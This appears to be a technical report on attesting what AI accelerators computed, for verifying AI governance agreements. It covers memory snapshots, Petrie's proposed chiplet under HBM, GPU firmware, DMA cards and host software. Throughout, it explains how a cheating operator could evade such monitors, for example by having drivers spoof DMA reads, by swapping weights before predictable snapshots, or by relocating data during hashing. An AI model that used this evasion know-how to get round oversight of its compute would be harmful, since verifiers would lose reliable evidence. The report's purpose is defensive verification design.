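# Attesting what an AI chip computed: memory snapshots, recorded GPU instructions and certified data

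## How AI accelerators use memory, and what attesting a workload means

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the large matrix calculations behind modern AI. Most of those in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs). Attesting a workload means producing signed evidence of what such a chip computed, which someone who does not control the chip can check.

Interest in attesting AI workloads comes mainly from people working on rules for AI. A government might require safety tests before a company deploys a powerful model, or two governments might agree to cap the size of the models they train. Checking compliance means finding out what a data center's chips have been doing, and very little of that is visible from outside. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime. The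 two jobs differ at most in their code and data, which both sit in the accelerator's memory while a job runs. This makes the memory an attractive place for a monitor, though there is no public record of anyone building one there.

### One training step, followed through memory

Accelerators keep their working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies mounted beside the accelerator die in the same package. All traffic to a stack passes through the logic layer at its bottom, the base die. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes HBM as a compromise between two older kinds of memory, SRAM, which is extremely fast but stores little in a given area, and the DDR memory of ordinary servers, which is cheap and dense but lacks bandwidth. The arithmetic in this report uses a *reference accelerator*, an illustrative chip with 192 GB of HBM in eight stacks, read at 8 TB/s in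 total. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have about this much memory and bandwidth.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, over thousands or millions of small steps. The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into shards and put one shard on each chip. An ordinary processor, the host CPU, directs the work. At the start of a step, the host copies a batch of training data into HBM and begins sending launch commands to the GPU. Each command specifies which kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) to run, how many parallel threads to use, and where in memory to read inputs and write outputs.

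The GPU fetches the kernel's code from HBM, unless an earlier launch left a copy in a cache on the die. Then it reads the weights. Suppose one layer of the model has a weight matrix of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers at two bytes each, or 537 MB. The reference accelerator needs 67 microseconds to read the matrix once at full speed, and its caches are far too small to hold it. So the GPU reads the matrix one tile at a time, multiplies each tile by the matching part of the layer's input, and keeps the running sums in registers, the tiny stores beside the arithmetic units. It writes only the finished output to HBM.

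Kernels compute each layer in turn until the model produces a prediction. More kernels compare the prediction with the training data and work backwards through the layers, computing a gradient for each weight, which measures how much, and in which direction, the error would change if the weight did. The chips exchange gradients over the links between them, and a last set of kernels reads the old weights and writes the updated ones to HBM. Each chip therefore holds an up-to-date result of the training run at every step, and Shavit's monitoring scheme relies on this. Inference, which means using a finished model, requires only the forward half of the process and leaves the weights unchanged.

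More data moves between the die and memory than across any other boundary in the machine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists the bandwidth of NVIDIA's H100 as about 3 TB/s to and from HBM, 900 GB/s over the links to neighbouring GPUs, and 128 GB/s over the route to the wider network. A monitor at the memory could observe the inputs and outputs of most kernels, but not the running sums in between.

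### The Prover, the Verifier and the claims between them

Research on this problem uses two terms from computer security. The Prover runs the chips and makes claims about their use, and the Verifier checks those claims. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the Prover can be a company or a government, and the Verifier can be a government body or a third party.

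Shavit assumes that the Prover is a "covert adversary", meaning that it may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* takes the idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, and states that cheating is deterred when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If exposure would harm a state twenty times as much as a secret training run would benefit it, a detection chance just over 5% is enough. The chance of detection also grows over time, so a violation that runs for thirty days, with an independent 5% chance of detection each day, has a 79% chance of being detected overall.

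This assumption makes the Verifier's job much easier than if it had to provide perfect security, but it has weaknesses. Cankaya notes that a Prover can rehearse its attacks on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use only those that work. A mismatch in the evidence might also come from a cosmic ray flipping a bit or a bug in the checking software, and the deterrent weakens if the Prover can plausibly blame a malfunction. The assumption also does not cover a Prover that does not mind being detected. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit.

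The claims themselves vary with the rule, but five keep coming up.

1. This is the model that ran. A rule that only tested models may go into service is worth little unless the Verifier can tie the weights on the chips to the weights that somebody tested.
2. The chips trained the model, or only used it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who reports 80% of a data centre as inference and 20% as training when the entire facility is working on one large training run.
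3. Training took this much computation. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs) and treat it as a rough proxy for capability. A developer could understate it by presenting successive stages of one run as several unrelated runs.
4. The training used this data and this method. Shavit's examples are whether a text dataset contains code for cyber attacks, and what fraction of the steps used reinforcement learning.
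5. Nothing else ran.

The last claim, that nothing else ran, differs from the other four because it requires an account of all the time on all the chips, rather than evidence about one job. Baker and colleagues divide this task into accounting for the known data centres and making sure that no hidden ones exist. A monitor attached to a chip can help only with the first, since it provides no evidence about chips that have no monitor.

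There is some disagreement about how detailed the evidence must be. Cankaya expects totals, such as a model's training FLOPs or the split between training and inference, to be too coarse to catch covert development or deployment, and asks for evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. He is considering a demanding case, where the Prover runs an approved model for a forbidden purpose. A Verifier checking a cap on the size of training runs would probably need less detail.

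### Hashes, commitments, signatures and attestations

The Prover will not simply hand over its weights, which may be its most valuable secret. In an agreement between rivals, it has to assume that the Verifier would like to steal them. Four cryptographic tools let the Prover make checkable claims without handing over the weights. A toy shard of three weights, 0.12, −0.40 and 0.07, can illustrate all four.

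A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data. The common hash function SHA-256 computes a 32-byte hash from the three weights, and changing 0.07 to 0.08 gives a completely different hash. The hash of a shard of ten billion weights is also 32 bytes. Nobody knows a feasible way to find a second input with the same hash as a given one.

The Prover sends that hash to the Verifier on Monday as a *commitment*. On Friday the Verifier may ask for the weights, hash whatever it receives, and compare the two hashes. The Prover can refuse, but it cannot pass off other weights as Monday's. If the weights are just three short numbers, the Verifier could find them by hashing one guess after another. The standard remedy is for the Prover to hash a long random number along with the data and reveal both on Friday. A real shard hardly needs this because it has too many possible values to guess. Shavit puts the number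 at far more than 2 to the power of a million, even after rounding every weight to a single bit.

A hash alone doesn't show where it came from, so the chip adds a *digital signature*. This is a tag that the chip computes from the message using a private key that never leaves its hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the tag was made from that message with that private key.

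An *attestation* is a signed statement about a device's state or activity, for example that chip 4417, running version 12 of its firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), held data with a particular hash at 14:03. The signature proves which key was used to sign the statement. The statement can be trusted only if the firmware worked correctly and nobody has extracted the key, and a Prover with unlimited physical access to the chip can attack both the firmware and the key.

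Versions of this already exist in software. Petrie and Aarne describe work by the company EQTY Lab in which security keys in the CPU and GPU sign both a record of the software first loaded on the machine and a session key. The session key then signs any code or data loaded later for training, and an auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. In Cankaya's design, the Verifier receives only signed hashes instead of the full logs, and the Prover keeps the underlying data. The Verifier later challenges the Prover to produce randomly chosen pieces of that data inside a secured checking facility.

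### Petrie's guarantee chiplet

*Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025), a poster at ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance*, proposes putting the monitor inside the accelerator's package. This "guarantee chiplet" would be a small open-source die integrated beneath the HBM stacks, where it could observe memory traffic directly. It might supply memory snapshots, GPU instructions, and probabilistic checks that a claimed workload is correct, made by verifying random subsets of the workload's computations and data transfers.

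Petrie gives three reasons for placing the chiplet under the memory stacks. It would have direct access to system memory, one design could serve several leading accelerators because they share the HBM standard, and its location would make it physically hard to tamper with. The aim is to give guarantees that do not rely on the integrity of any other component, including the main accelerator die.

A memory snapshot records what was in memory at one moment, and a record of instructions shows what the host asked the GPU to do, but neither shows that the GPU carried out those instructions. Three months before the poster, Petrie and Aarne considered instruction records useful if one trusts the accelerator to execute its instructions. Otherwise, they wanted a separate processor to recompute random portions of the results. A monitor that does not trust the accelerator die therefore depends heavily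 on these random checks.

The same report contains an early version of the chiplet idea. HBM then had little or no programmable computing ability, but Petrie and Aarne observed that memory makers were trying to add processors to it. They suggested that such processors could take snapshots and spot-check the accelerator's work. The chiplet remains a proposal. A year after the poster, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, still listed it among "proposed solutions".

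### Why no monitor can record everything

Storing all the memory traffic for the Verifier to search later would be impractical, even if the chips were idle half the time. The reference accelerator reads up to 8 TB per second, so one chip working at full bandwidth produces about 690 petabytes of traffic a day. Ten thousand such chips would produce 6.9 zettabytes a day.

Bandwidth is an obstacle as well as storage. One chip's traffic is more than sixty times what the H100's 128 GB/s route to the network could carry. Petrie and Aarne consider 10 GB/s already too fast for a solid-state drive to write. Even if each drive could write that fast, each accelerator would need more than 800 of them running in parallel.

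Hashing the whole stream would reduce what the Verifier has to store, but the Prover would still have to keep the original data or be able to regenerate it exactly, because the hash is useless without that data. Hashing would also use computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's HBM traffic, which is comparable work, would take around 11% of the chip's computing power.

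Every kind of evidence is therefore either a sample, such as a memory snapshot, or a summary, such as an instruction record. The reference accelerator can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds, so one full snapshot a day captures about one part in 3.6 million of the data that could have moved that day. For instruction records, Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is ten kernels a second at one kilobyte each, or 10 KB/s per accelerator, which comes to less than a gigabyte a day. If the true rate were a thousand times higher, a day's record would still fit on one ordinary drive.

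Sampling works better than these fractions suggest, because the chance of detecting false records depends on the number of samples, not their share of the total. Cankaya and colleagues give the formula for hashed records of network traffic, and it also holds for memory. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the Verifier opens *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance.

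Smaller violations take more checks to detect. Reaching the same 96% takes 63 checks if 5% of the records are false, and about 320,000 if one record in 100,000 is false. Sampling therefore works well for the large violations Baker and colleagues analyze, which occupy thousands of chips for months, but poorly for a brief hidden job. The formula also holds only if the Prover cannot predict which records the Verifier will sample, and the Verifier can recognize a false record when it opens one. The second condition is harder to meet for memory contents, because genuine and false weights both look like long lists of numbers.

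## Where to place the monitor and what each position misses

Petrie's chiplet would sit beneath the memory stacks. A monitor could also be firmware on the small processors inside the GPU, a network card or plug-in card that reads GPU memory, or software on the host CPU. Only the chiplet needs new accelerators. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that some mechanisms need only new firmware or drivers.

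| Position | What it can read | Who could feed it false readings | Main cost | Fits existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiplet or custom base die under the HBM | Everything stored in its stack and all traffic to it | The memory maker; the accelerator die can also bypass it | New silicon, some heat, years of waiting | No |
| Firmware inside the GPU | Memory, commands, performance counters | The GPU maker, or anyone who defeats its signature check | The GPU maker's cooperation | Yes, by update |
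| Card using direct memory access | Whatever memory the host's driver opens to it | The operator of the host, or hardware on the route | Extra or replacement cards | Yes |
| Software in a TEE on the host | Code, data and commands sent from the host | Anyone who can attack the host's memory physically | Mostly software | Yes, on hosts and GPUs with TEE support |

Bandwidth accounts for much of the difference in coverage. A monitor under the HBM is on the H100's 3 TB/s memory path, while a plug-in card has to read the memory over PCIe, the standard link for add-on devices, at 128 GB/s. NVLink, the link between GPUs, runs at 900 GB/s.

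### Under the memory stacks

What a chiplet below the memory stack could learn depends on how the accelerator and the memory divide their work. In current HBM systems, the memory controller sits entirely on the accelerator die. It translates each requested address into a channel, bank, row and column, then sends the stack low-level commands. A monitor below the stack would receive the data and a command like "read column 12 of row 4,000 in bank 3", but the command would not indicate that the row holds part of a model's seventh layer.

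Memory makers are redesigning the base die. ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Samsung moved its base dies to a 4-nanometre logic process with HBM4. The standard version still handles only basic data and test paths, and most of its area is passive wiring. In custom versions, Samsung plans to add the memory controller, a small fast memory for repairing failed cells, sensors for temperature, voltage and ageing, and self-test circuits. It later wants to add processing elements to do some of the accelerator's arithmetic.

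Samsung's list contains no security function, but adding one seems technically plausible. A self-test circuit already has to write patterns to the memory and read them back, which is close to what a snapshot requires. Micron (2025), another HBM maker, says it is working on secure boot and attestation for its memory and storage products. The main obstacle is probably commercial, since someone must be willing to pay for the function and let outsiders audit it.

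Heat also limits what the monitor can do. In *Beyond Host-Side Control*, Yogananda and Li (2026) simulated moving parts of the controller onto an HBM4 base die. In their model of a stack sixteen dies high, each extra watt in the base die raises the hottest memory die by about 2.3°C. The memory needs refreshing twice as often above 85°C and must stay below 95°C. If a stack already runs at 85°C, a one-watt monitor would keep it below 95°C, but a five-watt monitor would push it past that limit. Yogananda and Li estimate that the complete controller with its buffers draws about half a watt, so the heat limit leaves room for a modest processor, but not for one that hashes every byte passing through.

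The same simulations give a rough idea of how much delay a monitor could add before it slowed memory traffic. A link that added 10 nanoseconds in each direction barely reduced bandwidth, but at 40 nanoseconds the stack delivered only 84% to 93% of its normal rate when reading long runs of data. A monitor that had to approve each transfer might add such a delay, while one that only copies passing data would not. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes the performance loss from having a processor mediate all of a chip's traffic as an open engineering question.

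Copying data as it passes misses anything the GPU leaves untouched. To take a full snapshot, the monitor has to issue its own read commands, and these must not collide with the accelerator's commands. Yogananda and Li studied a similar arrangement for memory refresh, in which the base die issued the refresh commands itself and sent the accelerator a signal showing which banks were busy. This took 0.24 square millimetres of silicon and 0.12 watts, with no loss of bandwidth. A monitor could perhaps use the same kind of signal while it reads.

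Custom base dies would make a monitor easier to build, but they weaken Petrie's argument that one design could serve several accelerators. Custom HBM keeps the standard memory dies but replaces the standard interface with a narrower link to the accelerator, so each customer might need its own version of the monitor. The accelerator designer would also have more influence over the base die, making the monitor less independent of the chip it is meant to check.

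Samsung's long-term plan would be even more awkward for a monitor placed beneath the HBM. Its proposed zHBM stacks the memory dies directly on the processor and removes the interposer, the slab of silicon that now connects them side by side, so the accelerator itself would occupy that space. ServeTheHome gives no date for this.

### Firmware inside the GPU

NVIDIA's GPUs already contain processors that could do some of the monitoring. Petrie and Aarne cite a report of 10 to 40 small cores on each GPU, some of which make up the GPU System Processor, a control unit with access to the memory controllers and everything else on the chip. They expect firmware running on this processor to have direct access to the chip's state. The firmware could combine memory contents with information that never reaches HBM, such as counters of how many operations the GPU has performed.

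The H100 also has a working attestation system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces how the chip starts up in confidential computing mode, NVIDIA's extension of a TEE to the GPU. The chip checks NVIDIA's signature on its control firmware before running it, then signs a report of 64 measurements. Each measurement contains a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report identifies the software that controls the GPU but not the workload. If NVIDIA added a monitor to the firmware, the same mechanism could at least attest that the monitor was loaded.

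A Verifier would have to trust NVIDIA almost completely. The firmware is proprietary, and Gu and colleagues had to infer what the GPU's security processors do by intercepting messages between them and the driver. Even an NVIDIA conference talk and the company's patents differ on which processor handles attestation. The researchers also read all of the roughly four million control register positions visible from the host. In confidential computing mode, 1,042 still returned values other than zero or an error code, and no public documentation explains what most of them do.

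Firmware has the great advantage of needing no new hardware, but only the manufacturer can sign the update. This might be acceptable to a domestic regulator in the country where the GPU maker is based, but two rival governments would probably not both accept it. A Prover with physical access might also try to disrupt the chip's voltage while it checks the signature.

### A card that reads GPU memory

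A third party could build a monitor without NVIDIA's signature by using direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read memory without having the CPU copy the data. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026), the documentation for this feature, explains how a card reads a GPU:

1. A program on the host identifies a block of GPU memory.
2. NVIDIA's driver pins the block, so that it stays in place, and supplies the list of addresses at which the card will find it.
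3. The card sends read requests to those addresses over PCIe and receives the data.

The Prover runs the host, so a modified driver could give the card addresses outside the GPU's memory. Suppose the GPU is training a forbidden model, and the driver directs the card to a copy of an approved model in the host's own memory. The card hashes the approved weights and signs the result, producing a genuine attestation of data that never came from the GPU. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated actor might also spoof the card's reads in hardware, because the reads pass through several components. Their research plan lists how to increase confidence in these reads as an open question.

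A card reading at 128 GB/s also needs 1.5 seconds to copy the reference accelerator's 192 GB. The chip can move 12 TB to and from its memory in that time, so the snapshot would mix data from many moments unless the workload paused. NVIDIA warns that a card may receive stale data from "unified memory", which moves between the host and the GPU as needed. Confidential computing mode currently blocks third-party cards from reading protected GPU memory, so a Verifier can't simply combine a card with that mode.

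Despite this, Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outside developers to modify. Operators already replace these cards, and a network card sits on the main route between servers. If somebody feeds it false traffic, the other servers receive the false data, and the job fails or produces the wrong result. Its readings of HBM have no such protection, because they are a side channel that the GPU does not depend on.

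Baker and colleagues favour considering separate devices because they can be added to existing chips and don't rely on the chips' own security features. But a device can be physically separate and still rely on the host and the GPU to give it the right data, as a DMA card does.

### Software on the host

Every job begins on the host, so software there can record the code, data and commands before they reach the GPU. Running this software inside a TEE lets a Verifier confirm which software produced the record. The host is the cheapest position for the monitor and the fastest to deploy. In Gu and colleagues' test system, existing programs ran unmodified in confidential computing mode, although the setup supported only one GPU at a time.

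The host record shows what went to the GPU, which may differ from what the GPU did. Gu and colleagues found that part of the message queue between the driver and the GPU was unencrypted. An attacker controlling the machine could change the queue's position markers so that management commands repeated, disappeared or arrived in a different order. The commands remained encrypted, but a log made before they entered the queue would no longer match what the GPU received.

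Physical access is a more basic weakness here. Intel (2025) acknowledged two attacks in which researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory, which let them target secrets protected by SGX, an Intel TEE technology, including the keys that sign attestations. The Prover can also run other jobs outside the TEE. Petrie and Aarne therefore think this approach may suffice for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it, and could serve as a stopgap in international agreements.

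### How long the hardware would take

A new chiplet is useful only once enough accelerators have one. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate 1 to 4 years to add integrated hardware to all the leading designs. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. If that work started at the end of 2026, the transition would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

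Other estimates overlap with this. Ansari cites 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years to spread, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 2 to 5 years for new chips with stronger security, including the time they need to become most of the stock. The 2-year figure looks optimistic, since Petrie and Aarne allow more than two years for replacing old chips alone. None of these figures comes from an attempt to put a monitor under HBM.

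Retrofitting would be faster. The same report on verification mechanisms estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips would take 1 to 3 years. Petrie and Aarne suggest 2 to 4 years for their network card design if integration goes smoothly, with a budget of $10 million to $100 million. An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore have to begin with firmware, cards or host software, despite a chiplet's advantages.

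### Computation that never reaches HBM

A monitor under the memory can observe only what crosses into memory. In the previous section's example, the GPU multiplied a layer's input by a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix. If the input is a matrix of the same size, the job takes about 8.8 trillion operations. The GPU must read two matrices and write one, which moves 1.6 GB if it reads each input only once. That is more than 5,000 operations for every byte the monitor can observe.

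The rest happens on the die, in the registers and in shared memory, a small scratchpad where groups of threads keep the tiles they are working on. The caches also serve repeated reads without going back to HBM, so the code of a kernel that the GPU launches a thousand times may appear in the traffic only once.

This loses little information about honest workloads, because the inputs and outputs are enough to recheck the result. The monitor could still miss a hidden job small enough to fit on the die. An H100's main cache holds about 50 MB, enough for 25 million weights at two bytes each, while a model of ten billion weights takes 20 GB. The Prover would need at least 400 chips to hold the larger model in cache, and those chips would have to pass data to each other constantly and could not use their caches for much else.

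Some accelerators work this way by design. d-Matrix (2025) describes Corsair, a card for running trained models, as having 2 GB of on-chip memory that delivers 150 TB/s, plus 256 GB of LPDDR5, a type of memory common in laptops and phones. Corsair has no HBM for a chiplet to sit beneath. According to SemiAnalysis, all the leading accelerators used for generative AI had HBM as of August 2025, so chips like Corsair were exceptions. A rule enforced only through HBM would give developers a reason to buy more chips without it.

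The arithmetic units can also receive data directly from the host's memory over PCIe, or from another GPU's memory over NVLink. Data from another GPU is less of a problem if that GPU has its own monitor, because the data passes that monitor when it leaves HBM. The host's memory has no such monitor. Reading weights from it is slow, at 128 GB/s, but a Prover willing to accept that speed could use it for a small model or for training data that it wants to keep out of a snapshot.

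Confidential computing mode partly closes this gap. According to Gu and colleagues, once a compute engine has used the protected region of GPU memory, the hardware blocks it from reading anywhere else. Data from the host must therefore enter that region before the engine can read it, and a monitor under the HBM could find it there. But the accelerator die enforces the restriction, so it holds only if the die works as described.

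### One stack holds an eighth of each array

Accelerators spread data over all their memory so they can read from every part of it at once. One HBM4 stack has 32 channels, each divided in two, and the memory controller on the accelerator die determines where each piece of data goes.

Suppose the reference accelerator spreads its memory across its eight stacks in 512-byte blocks, one to each stack in turn. (Real chips use more complicated patterns.) One row of the example matrix is 32,768 bytes, or 64 blocks. The monitor under the first stack gets eight blocks from each row: 1, 9, 17 and so on. In total it gets 67 MB of the 537 MB matrix, in fragments of 256 numbers with gaps between them. It could count traffic or compute a hash, but it could not recheck most of the matrix's outputs, because each one depends on numbers from all eight stacks.

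The monitors must therefore pool their readings. This can be simple for a snapshot, where each monitor hashes its own share and one of them hashes the eight results together. The monitors have to act at the same moment, because 8 GB can move in one millisecond. Rechecking arithmetic is harder because the monitors have to exchange the numbers themselves, and stacks in current packages have no direct links to one another. Petrie's short abstract does not explain how the chiplets would communicate.

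To reassemble the array, the Verifier also needs the map from addresses to stacks, which comes from the accelerator. A false map would do limited damage because HBM4 reads and writes at least 32 bytes at a time, so the Prover could misstate the order of these pieces but not their contents. If a piece holds a sequence of sixteen 16-bit weights that appears nowhere in an approved model, reordering the pieces cannot make it match. The risk is smaller still if the chip designer publishes the map in advance.

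### Encrypted memory

On an H100, code and data sit unencrypted in HBM while the GPU works on them, even in confidential computing mode. NVIDIA relies on memory inside the package being hard to probe. CPUs with TEEs already encrypt the main memory of protected virtual machines, and a GPU maker might do the same, particularly if someone proposed placing a third party's chip under the memory. Even without hardware encryption, the Prover could hide data from a monitor by having kernels encrypt it before writing and decrypt it after reading, a technique Petrie and Aarne mention as a way to protect secrets.

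The monitor would then be hashing ciphertext, which is still useful if the Prover later has to reveal the key. The Verifier encrypts the claimed weights with that key and checks that the hash of the result matches the monitor's. The key must be short and the encryption method fixed in advance. If the Prover can choose a key as long as the data, it can make the ciphertext decrypt to anything, so the hash no longer commits it to specific weights. For example, if decryption XORs the ciphertext with the key, the ciphertext 1010 decrypts to 0011 with the key 1001 and to 1111 with the key 0101.

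This trick fails with a standard 256-bit key. There are 2 to the power of 256 possible keys, but a gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion possible contents, so the chance that any key turns one model's ciphertext into another model's weights is effectively zero. The Verifier could then treat any memory that the Prover cannot decrypt as unexplained. However, unless the monitor also has the key, encryption prevents it from rechecking the arithmetic or drawing other conclusions on the spot.

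### What a compromised accelerator die could fake

Petrie aims for guarantees that do not rely on any other component, including the main accelerator die. If the chiplets work correctly but the die has a hidden circuit or secretly altered firmware that the Prover controls, the Prover can fake some kinds of evidence but not others.

The contents of the memory are the hardest to fake, because the chiplet reads the memory dies that the GPU itself uses, whereas a DMA card gets a copy from the GPU. To make an approved model appear in a snapshot, the Prover has to store it in that memory. If the model takes up 120 GB of the reference accelerator's memory, at most 72 GB remains for hidden weights, and these will also be in the snapshot. Moving them to the host before the snapshot would take more than half a second at PCIe speed and produce a burst of traffic that the monitors could record.

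Traffic counts also survive, and they set limits on what the chip can have done. When a language model generates text, the GPU reads all the weights from HBM for each step (one step can serve many users). The reference accelerator can therefore run a conventional model with 100 GB of weights at no more than 80 steps a second. If the monitors recorded average reads of 800 GB/s, the chip averaged at most 8 steps a second on any such model held in HBM, regardless of what the die reports. This limit does not apply to models small enough to fit in the caches, or to weights that arrive over other links.

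Random rechecks also work regardless of which circuit did the computation. A monitor that has the inputs and an output of a claimed multiplication can recompute that output and compare the two. A match shows that the number is correct, but the die could still have been doing other work at the same time.

An instruction record from the chiplet is much less reliable. The chiplet can establish that an approved kernel's code was in memory and that the GPU fetched it, but a compromised die could discard that code and run something else. The die's own operation counts are equally unreliable, because the chiplet cannot observe the arithmetic. For the same reason, the chiplet cannot establish that nothing else ran, at least for small jobs and jobs fed through PCIe or NVLink.

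The chiplet's reports probably also have to leave the package through the accelerator die or the circuit board. A compromised die could not alter the reports without breaking the signature, but it could block or delay them, so a Verifier would have to treat missing reports as a violation rather than a fault. Petrie's claim is therefore sound for what the memory held, how much data moved, and the correctness of results that a monitor rechecks. For a complete account of what the chip did, the Verifier still has to trust the die or find evidence from outside the memory.

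## Taking a memory snapshot that cannot be changed afterwards

Training overwrites the weights at every step, so an accelerator rarely holds exactly the same data for more than a few seconds. The Verifier may not ask about that data until weeks later. A snapshot deals with this by fixing the contents of memory at one moment with a hash, so that the Prover cannot later substitute something more innocent. Shavit proposes doing this with firmware on the accelerator, in six steps:

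1. At every clock cycle, the firmware has a very small chance of raising an interrupt.
2. The interrupt briefly freezes the chip's work.
3. The firmware sends a copy of the region of memory that holds the weights to the host CPU, which saves it in storage that the Prover controls.
4. The firmware hashes the same region, using a publicly agreed hash function.
5. It either stores the hash in permanent memory on the chip, where only the firmware can write, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts.
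6. The chip resumes work. If it sent the hash to a server, it first waits for an acknowledgement.

Storing the hash on the chip suits data centres with no outside connection. Wherever the hash is stored, it serves as a commitment, and the Prover keeps the weights in case the Verifier asks for them.

A Prover that has lost the data cannot answer, so an honest Prover has a good reason to keep it safe. If 10,000 reference accelerators each save their full 192 GB once every ten days, the Prover has to store 192 TB of new data a day. Saving only the weights takes less, and chips with identical shards can share one copy. But then the firmware has to know where the weights are, which depends on the training code. Shavit suggests recording the region that the Prover names, together with the compiled code, so that the Verifier can check the claim afterwards. Hashing the whole memory postpones the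 problem, since somebody still has to find the weights later.

The time of each snapshot also needs protection. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes similar records for small embedded devices that check themselves for malware. Each record contains the time, a hash of the memory, and a tag computed from both with a secret key. The device can keep these records in unprotected storage, because malware without the key can delete or damage a record but cannot forge one, and a missing record is evidence of tampering. However, software must not be able to change the clock. Otherwise, a Prover could discard an incriminating snapshot, load approved weights, turn back the clock, and have the chip take a clean snapshot with the same timestamp.

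### Why the moment must be unpredictable

A Prover that knew the snapshot schedule could replace the real weights with approved ones just before each snapshot and put the real ones back afterwards. Replacing everything in the reference accelerator's memory takes a few seconds over PCIe, so with one snapshot every ten days, cheating would take up almost none of the accelerator's time.

ERASMUS prevents this with a timer that the malware cannot read. After each measurement, a pseudorandom generator with a secret starting value picks the next interval between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit creates a small weakness, because malware can run unmeasured until that much time has passed. Shavit's scheme avoids this by giving every clock cycle the same probability of triggering a snapshot, so a snapshot is just as likely in the next hour whether the last one happened a minute ago or a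 month ago. The drawback is irregular coverage. At an average of one snapshot every ten days, a chip has a 5% chance of going thirty days without one.

The Verifier could instead have a central server tell the chips when to take a snapshot. Shavit mentions this option but warns that the Prover might swap the weights before passing on the message. Even a Prover that could not read the message could delay it.

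The freeze also has to be fast. Ordinary software for copying GPU memory waits for running kernels to finish, which can take 100 milliseconds, and the reference accelerator can overwrite its entire memory in about 24 milliseconds. A Prover could try to write kernels that detect signs of a snapshot and wipe the weights. The wipe might not set the training run back, because large runs often keep identical shards on several chips and the Prover could restore the lost shard from another chip. A monitor would be safer if it could stop kernels partway through.

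### Memory that changes while the monitor reads it

If the chip keeps working during the snapshot, the result may not match any state the memory was ever in. Suppose the monitor takes two seconds to hash a shard, and the GPU updates the weights after one second. The first half of the hashed data comes from step 5,000 of the training run and the second half from step 5,001. An honest Prover would have trouble explaining this mixture. The Prover could also look guilty if the monitor reads the memory once for the hash and again for the stored copy, because the two might not match.

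A dishonest Prover could exploit the delay. *Temporal Consistency of Integrity-Ensuring Computations and Applications to Embedded Systems Security* (Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) describes malware that waits in the second half of memory while the device hashes the first half. The malware then interrupts the hashing, copies itself into the first half, erases the original, and lets the hashing continue. The device reads every location but never reads the malware. The Prover could move hidden weights in the same way if the GPU had enough free memory.

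The same paper compares several ways to prevent this:

- **Locking everything.** Nothing can change the memory until the hash is complete. This is the safest option and the most disruptive.
- **Unlocking each block after hashing it.** The hash matches the memory as it was at the start, and work can resume gradually.
- **Locking each block when its turn comes.** The hash matches the memory as it was at the end, so malware has time to erase itself before the process reaches it.
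- **Copying first.** The device locks the memory only while it makes a copy, then hashes the copy. This requires spare memory.
- **Copying on write.** The device duplicates a block only when a program is about to change it, which saves time if few blocks change.

Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues tested the first four on a small 1 GHz board, where hashing 96 MB took about four seconds. They preferred copying the memory first, because it added only about 8% to the total time and kept the memory locked very briefly. The same reasoning applies to a data-centre GPU, which is vastly faster but can also copy data much more quickly than it can hash it.

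For devices that cannot stop at all, *SMARM+* (2026) analyses hashing memory blocks in a secret, shuffled order. Malware that fits in one block can move after each measurement, but the secret order prevents it from reliably avoiding the next one. With *n* blocks, each measurement has a 1 in *n* chance of catching it, so it escapes a full pass with probability (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, or about 37% when *n* is large. This is poor protection against such small malware, but anything filling ten blocks has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of escaping, and a large model's weights would fill thousands. Shuffling could therefore work well against large hidden models, although the hash would still combine memory contents from different moments.

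### What current checkpointing systems achieve

Data-centre operators already checkpoint running GPUs, meaning they copy the memory so that a job can recover from a fault or move to another machine. Checkpointing is the best available guide to the overhead of a snapshot on real hardware, though these systems are designed for owners who want them to work.

*CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on functions in NVIDIA's driver. The software blocks new GPU commands, waits for current work to finish, copies the GPU's memory to the host, and saves everything to disk. The researchers tested it on an H100 training Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, which used 54 GB of GPU memory. One checkpoint took 77 seconds and froze the application for about 51 of them. Most of the frozen time was spent writing to disk, which a snapshot could do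 after the chip resumed. But copying to the host's memory was also slow, and took 28 seconds for another model that used 58 GB.

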